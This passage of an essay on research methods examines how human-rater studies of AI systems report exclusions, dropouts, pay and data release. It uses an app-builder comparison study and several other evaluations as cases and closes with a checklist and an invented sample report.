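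| Stage | Comparisons left (share of original, of previous stage) | Mean per rater | Median per rater | Bolt–Firebase | Bolt–Replit | Firebase–Replit | Firebase Studio's win rate, ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,410 (100%, –) | 5.3 | *Not reported* | 1,379 | 1,603 | 1,428 | *Not reported* |
| Base filters | 3,751 (85%, 85%) | 9.3 | *Not reported* | 1,157 | 1,370 | 1,224 | *Not reported* |
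| Smoke test | 1,986 (45%, 53%) | 9.7 | *Not reported* | 615 | 740 | 631 | *Not reported* |
| Both apps appeared | 1,071 (24%, 54%) | At least 5.2 | *Not reported* | 309 | 401 | 361 | 42.5% |

A good table would also put the time floor and the limit on comparisons in separate rows. The paper combines them, so readers have to work out from the totals that the time floor accounted for nearly all the removals.

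The counts for each pair are worth including because they show where data loss was uneven. The base filters and the smoke test each removed similar shares of comparisons from all three pairs, but the last rule kept 57% of the comparisons between Firebase Studio and Replit and only 50% of those between Bolt and Firebase Studio. The pair with the top two services therefore lost the most data, because of missing apps rather than careless raters.

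The blanks in the final column matter most, and they would have been the easiest to fill because the researchers already had the answers and the software to analyse them.

### The table of kept and removed raters

The second table needs a separate column for each filter.

| Characteristic | Kept (205) | Removed by base filters (424) | Removed by smoke test (199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, familiarity with AI | *Link lost* | *Link lost* | *Link lost* |
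| Device and screen size | *Not reported* | *Not reported* | *Not reported* |
| Time in the survey | At least 12.5 minutes | Mostly less than 12.5 minutes | At least 12.5 minutes |
| Mean comparisons per rater | 9.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Reports that a single app had appeared | 68.6% | 77.1% | 80.8% |
| "No preference" on ease of use | About 34% | *Not reported* | *Not reported* |
| Firebase Studio's win rate on ease of use | 42.5% | *Not reported* | *Not reported* |

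The table has two kinds of blank because they call for different responses. A reader can ask the researchers for a result they didn't report, but nobody can fill in the first row because the team can no longer match background answers to raters.

Where the data exist, each gap between kept and removed raters should come with its confidence interval.

### Queries about the app-builder paper

The first question is how many people started. The paper's main text gives 282 recruits, its table of stages begins with 828 people, and 999 people supplied background details. Depending on which number is right, the study kept 73%, 25% or 21% of its raters. Someone who read only the main text would think most raters had passed. The 282 may be a typo or may describe an earlier wave of recruitment, but the paper doesn't explain it.

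The ages of those 999 people are also odd, with 301 aged 45 to 54 and only eight who gave an older age. The researchers write that they set no eligibility criteria "such as technical background", but such a steep drop is hard to explain without an age limit or quota in recruitment. If there was one, it was the study's first filter and belongs in the table.

The main text and the appendix also describe different time rules:

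| Rule | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | Yes, no figure | 12.5 minutes |
| Maximum total time, to prevent fatigue | Yes, no figure | Not among the filters, though sessions had a 15-minute limit |
| Maximum time per question, to prevent bots | Yes, no figure | Absent |
| Limit on comparisons | Absent | Fewer than 20 |

The third rule, a maximum time per question, would do little to stop bots, which tend to answer quickly. The researchers may have meant a minimum. Anyone repeating the filtering would have to guess which description to follow, though the appendix is probably the better choice because it gives thresholds.

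The abstract describes a study "involving 205 participants and 1,071 quality-filtered pairwise comparisons". The 205 participants completed 1,986 comparisons, but the study excluded 915 of these because at least one app was missing. Some participants may have seen no pair in which both apps appeared, so the ranking could be based on fewer than 205 people.

Two statements about the data don't fit the rest of the paper. The abstract lists "perceived completeness" among the qualities raters assessed, but the published questionnaire has no such question and the paper gives no result for it. The results section says the background data "will allow the analysis of whether preferences vary across experience levels", but that analysis is no longer possible for the raters who produced the ranking because the link has been lost.

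These are mostly reporting faults, and correcting a few sentences would fix them. None is evidence that Firebase Studio's lead is wrong. Publishing counts by stage and by pair was good practice, because readers couldn't have found most of the problems without them.

### Disclosure in other studies

Even a brief retention report can be useful. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones of the kind that might serve as legal evidence. It reports that 136 people finished and 69 others started but did not finish, so readers can calculate that 34% of those who started dropped out. It also reports excluding 146 "unsure" answers, 5.4% of the total, from its accuracy figures.

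*Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a study of how human-like AI-generated music sounds to listeners, gives enough detail for a full table. Participants heard five pairs of recordings, and the last pair included a piece by Beethoven.

| Stage | People left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in | 653 | – |
| Reached the fifth pair | 504 | 77% |
| Knew the Beethoven piece and identified it correctly | 337 | 67% |
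| Had not claimed to know any song in the first four pairs | 308 | 91% |

Because the rules are explicit, a reader can disagree with them. The second rule removed a third of the people who reached it, and it tests musical knowledge as well as attention. Someone who listened carefully but didn't know the piece's name would fail. The remaining listeners probably know more classical music than the people who logged in, which could affect how they judge AI-generated songs.

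In the much larger Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 annotators in five countries made 233,319 comparisons of chatbot replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the median number of comparisons per annotator (67) and plots how many conversations each person completed, which few studies do.

The researchers began screening with ten training tasks per person. Some were attention tests in which only one reply was relevant to the request. For a science essay request, for example, the other replies might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. In the main phase, they removed people who repeatedly gave poor written explanations for their choices, pasted in the same text or seemed to use AI to write their explanations.

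The paper reports that more than 350 people were removed, but not how many each rule removed, and its account of the quality checks gives no starting total. It is also unclear whether the 3,603 include the people removed. This hardly affects the exclusion rate. Taking 350 as the number removed, the rate is 9.7% if they are among the 3,603 and 8.9% if they are not. The ambiguity matters more to users of the dataset, who can't tell whether it contains answers from annotators the researchers considered unreliable.

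The paper also omits the number who quit, but it describes one group at risk. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. Language may have been another obstacle, because two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English but annotators had to write their explanations in English for the auditors to read. A rule against poor explanations may therefore have removed some careful annotators who write English badly.

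*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) reports a contest between AI systems that make teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. In the crowd stage, 59 raters from Prolific made 246 comparisons among ten systems. Each rater had to spend at least 15 seconds on the page explaining the criteria, play both videos to the end and write a reason for each choice. The session ended with a comprehension check.

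These rules are precise, but the paper doesn't report how many raters started. That omission matters more here than it would elsewhere because the interface enforces the rules, so raters can only comply or leave. People who would have failed a filter in another study become dropouts in this one. Sessions averaged about 70 minutes, long enough for raters to lose patience.

The paper states that failing the comprehension check "permits" the researchers to exclude a session. It doesn't give the number of failures or exclusions, or explain how the researchers decided. Other figures need explaining as well:

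- The two rounds of comparisons had 190 and 50, which add up to 240 rather than 246.
- Raters had to write a reason before they could submit a vote, yet written reasons are available for only 145 of the 246 comparisons.
- No pair of systems was supposed to get more than two comparisons above the least-used pair. Two of the 45 possible pairs got none, while one got at least 20.

The last point affects the ranking most directly, since the sampling rule was meant to keep the comparisons balanced. A table of counts per pair would have revealed the problem, or shown that the rule worked differently from its description. The paper is better on other decisions that could have influenced the result. Lin and colleagues fixed the total budget in advance and chose the third finalist using tie-breakers they had already specified.

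### What reporting standards ask for

Medicine has had a standard for reporting losses and exclusions since the 1990s. Under CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, researchers should report them for each treatment group, with reasons. In a pairwise study, the nearest equivalent to a treatment group is the pair of systems being compared, which is another reason to count them by pair.

Studies of AI systems can go further than most trials by reporting which responses the excluded raters preferred, since their ratings are usually still in the dataset.

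Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, developed a checklist for online experiments after interviewing ten experts and examining 171 papers. The list of features behind it includes:

- the criteria for rejecting an answer
- how the researchers chose the questions with known answers, how often these appeared, and how many a worker could miss
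- any checks during or after the task
- any steps to prevent dropout
- whether people could take part more than once
- the dates on which the experiment ran

Ramírez and colleagues found that papers often reported some features of an experiment and tended to under-report others. They also cite earlier work that found most papers left out details such as worker qualifications, task design and the criteria for rejecting answers. A paper may not mention exclusions because it excluded nobody. That explanation is less likely for dropouts, because nearly every online study loses someone. Their audit covers experiments published by 2021, many of them unrelated to ranking AI systems, so current practice in AI evaluation could be better or worse.

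*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey in a neighbouring field, looked at datasets in which people had labelled hate speech. About half of them (69) either didn't report how their creators checked quality or were unclear about it.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting crowdsourced datasets, includes a worked example that shows a good answer can be short. Annotators judged how offensive tweets were, in batches of 40 questions. Five questions in each batch tested quality. One told the annotator which answer to give, two repeated earlier questions, and two concerned tweets that the researchers expected everyone to judge alike. The researchers removed every batch with two or more wrong answers, which came to 12% of the data. The account would be complete if it also gave the number of annotators who lost some or all of their batches.

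### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a filtered evaluation, the plan should include every exclusion rule and its threshold, the order in which the rules will be applied, the main outcome, and when recruitment will stop. A promise to "exclude inattentive participants" achieves very little because it doesn't specify any thresholds.

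*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), which tested how well people recognise AI-generated video, preregistered the quality criteria for one of its experiments. It recruited 400 people and analysed data from 355 of them. Preregistration gives readers less reason to suspect that the researchers chose the criteria to suit the result, though readers may still think the criteria too strict or too lenient.

Ortiz and colleagues write that they based their filters on the behaviour they observed in the survey. They don't report whether they had also seen the preferences by then. A team that sets its filters after seeing the data can still guard against fitting the thresholds to the ranking. It can split the raters at random into two halves, set the thresholds on one half and report the ranking from the other. That leaves only half the data for the ranking, which may be too little for a study that has already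 lost three-quarters of its raters. The team can instead state that it chose the thresholds afterwards and show the ranking under several others.

### Paying excluded raters

Refusing to pay a rater is a separate decision from leaving their answers out of the analysis, and it needs much stronger evidence. A rater who fails a smoke test may have misread one page and then judged nine pairs carefully. On a panel that tracks approval rates, a wrongful rejection also makes it harder for that person to join other studies and distorts those studies, since their researchers may filter by approval rate.

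A reasonable policy is to pay everyone who finishes in apparent good faith, and to refuse payment only for clear fraud, such as one person using several accounts. Guaranteed pay may let in a few more careless raters, but people whose pay depends on passing checks have a reason to hunt for the checks instead of looking at the outputs.

The cost is usually modest. Lin and colleagues paid about £7 an hour. At that rate, paying all 199 people who failed the smoke test in the app-builder study for a full 15 minutes would cost about £350.

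A report should give the hourly rate, the policy on paying for partial sessions and the number of people refused payment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report paying $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Ortiz and colleagues give no figure. Pay matters for retention as well as fairness, because low pay is one of the more likely reasons people leave early.

### Releasing the data

The most useful thing that researchers can publish is the unfiltered file, with names and panel IDs removed. Each row should be one comparison and contain:

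- a random code for the rater
- the prompt, the two systems and the side on which each appeared
- every answer and the time it took
- a pass or fail for each filter
- the stage at which the rater left

The data file should list each participant's result on each filter. This is better than a single "excluded" label because another analyst can then drop one rule, change the order of the rules, or count the people who failed two of them. The file should also include the answers of people who quit partway, which researchers often delete before anyone counts them.

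Ortiz and colleagues released their prompts and the 288 generated apps, so another team could show the same apps to new raters. The paper doesn't mention releasing the individual ratings, so nobody outside the team can check whether the filters affected the ranking. Community Alignment is public and keeps each annotator's choices separate, and Lin and colleagues released their human judgments without personal identifiers.

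Even with names removed, a rater's age, country, occupation and exact start time may be enough to identify them, and written comments can reveal more. The team can reduce the risk by using broad age brackets and rounded times, and by publishing rare characteristics only as totals for each stage. The consent form has to mention the data release, so researchers need to plan for it before recruiting anyone. Lin and colleagues stored identities separately on encrypted drives, which protects raters and can still let the team link records while it needs to.

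### Questions for a published study

1. How many people started, and is the number the same throughout the paper?
2. Are the rules exact enough for someone else to apply?
3. Did the researchers fix the rules before they saw any preferences?
4. How many people quit, and how many did the researchers remove?
5. Could the systems' outputs, or a rater's taste, affect who passed?
6. How did the removed raters differ from those kept?
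7. Which system wins when everyone is included?
8. Can an outsider obtain the data and rerun the ranking?

A missing answer matters more when the filters removed more data. If they discarded only 2% of a system's comparisons, a clear winner would still win whatever the other answers are. The seventh question is the most important one to pursue when they discarded half.

A researcher can answer most of these questions in one paragraph. Here is an example from an invented study:

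> In March 2026, 412 people on Prolific started our survey. Of these, 48 quit before the last of nine pairs, leaving 364 raters and 3,276 comparisons. Under our only exclusion rule, which we registered before recruiting, we removed the 29 raters (8%) who failed both smoke tests, along with their 261 comparisons. Among the remaining 335 raters, system A won 58% of 3,015 comparisons with system B (95% interval 56% to 60%, resampling raters). Before exclusions it won 57%. Phone users made up 41% of the raters we removed and 27% of those we kept. We paid everyone who finished, and paid those who quit for each pair they had judged. The public file contains every answer, including those from people who quit, and the stage at which each rater left.
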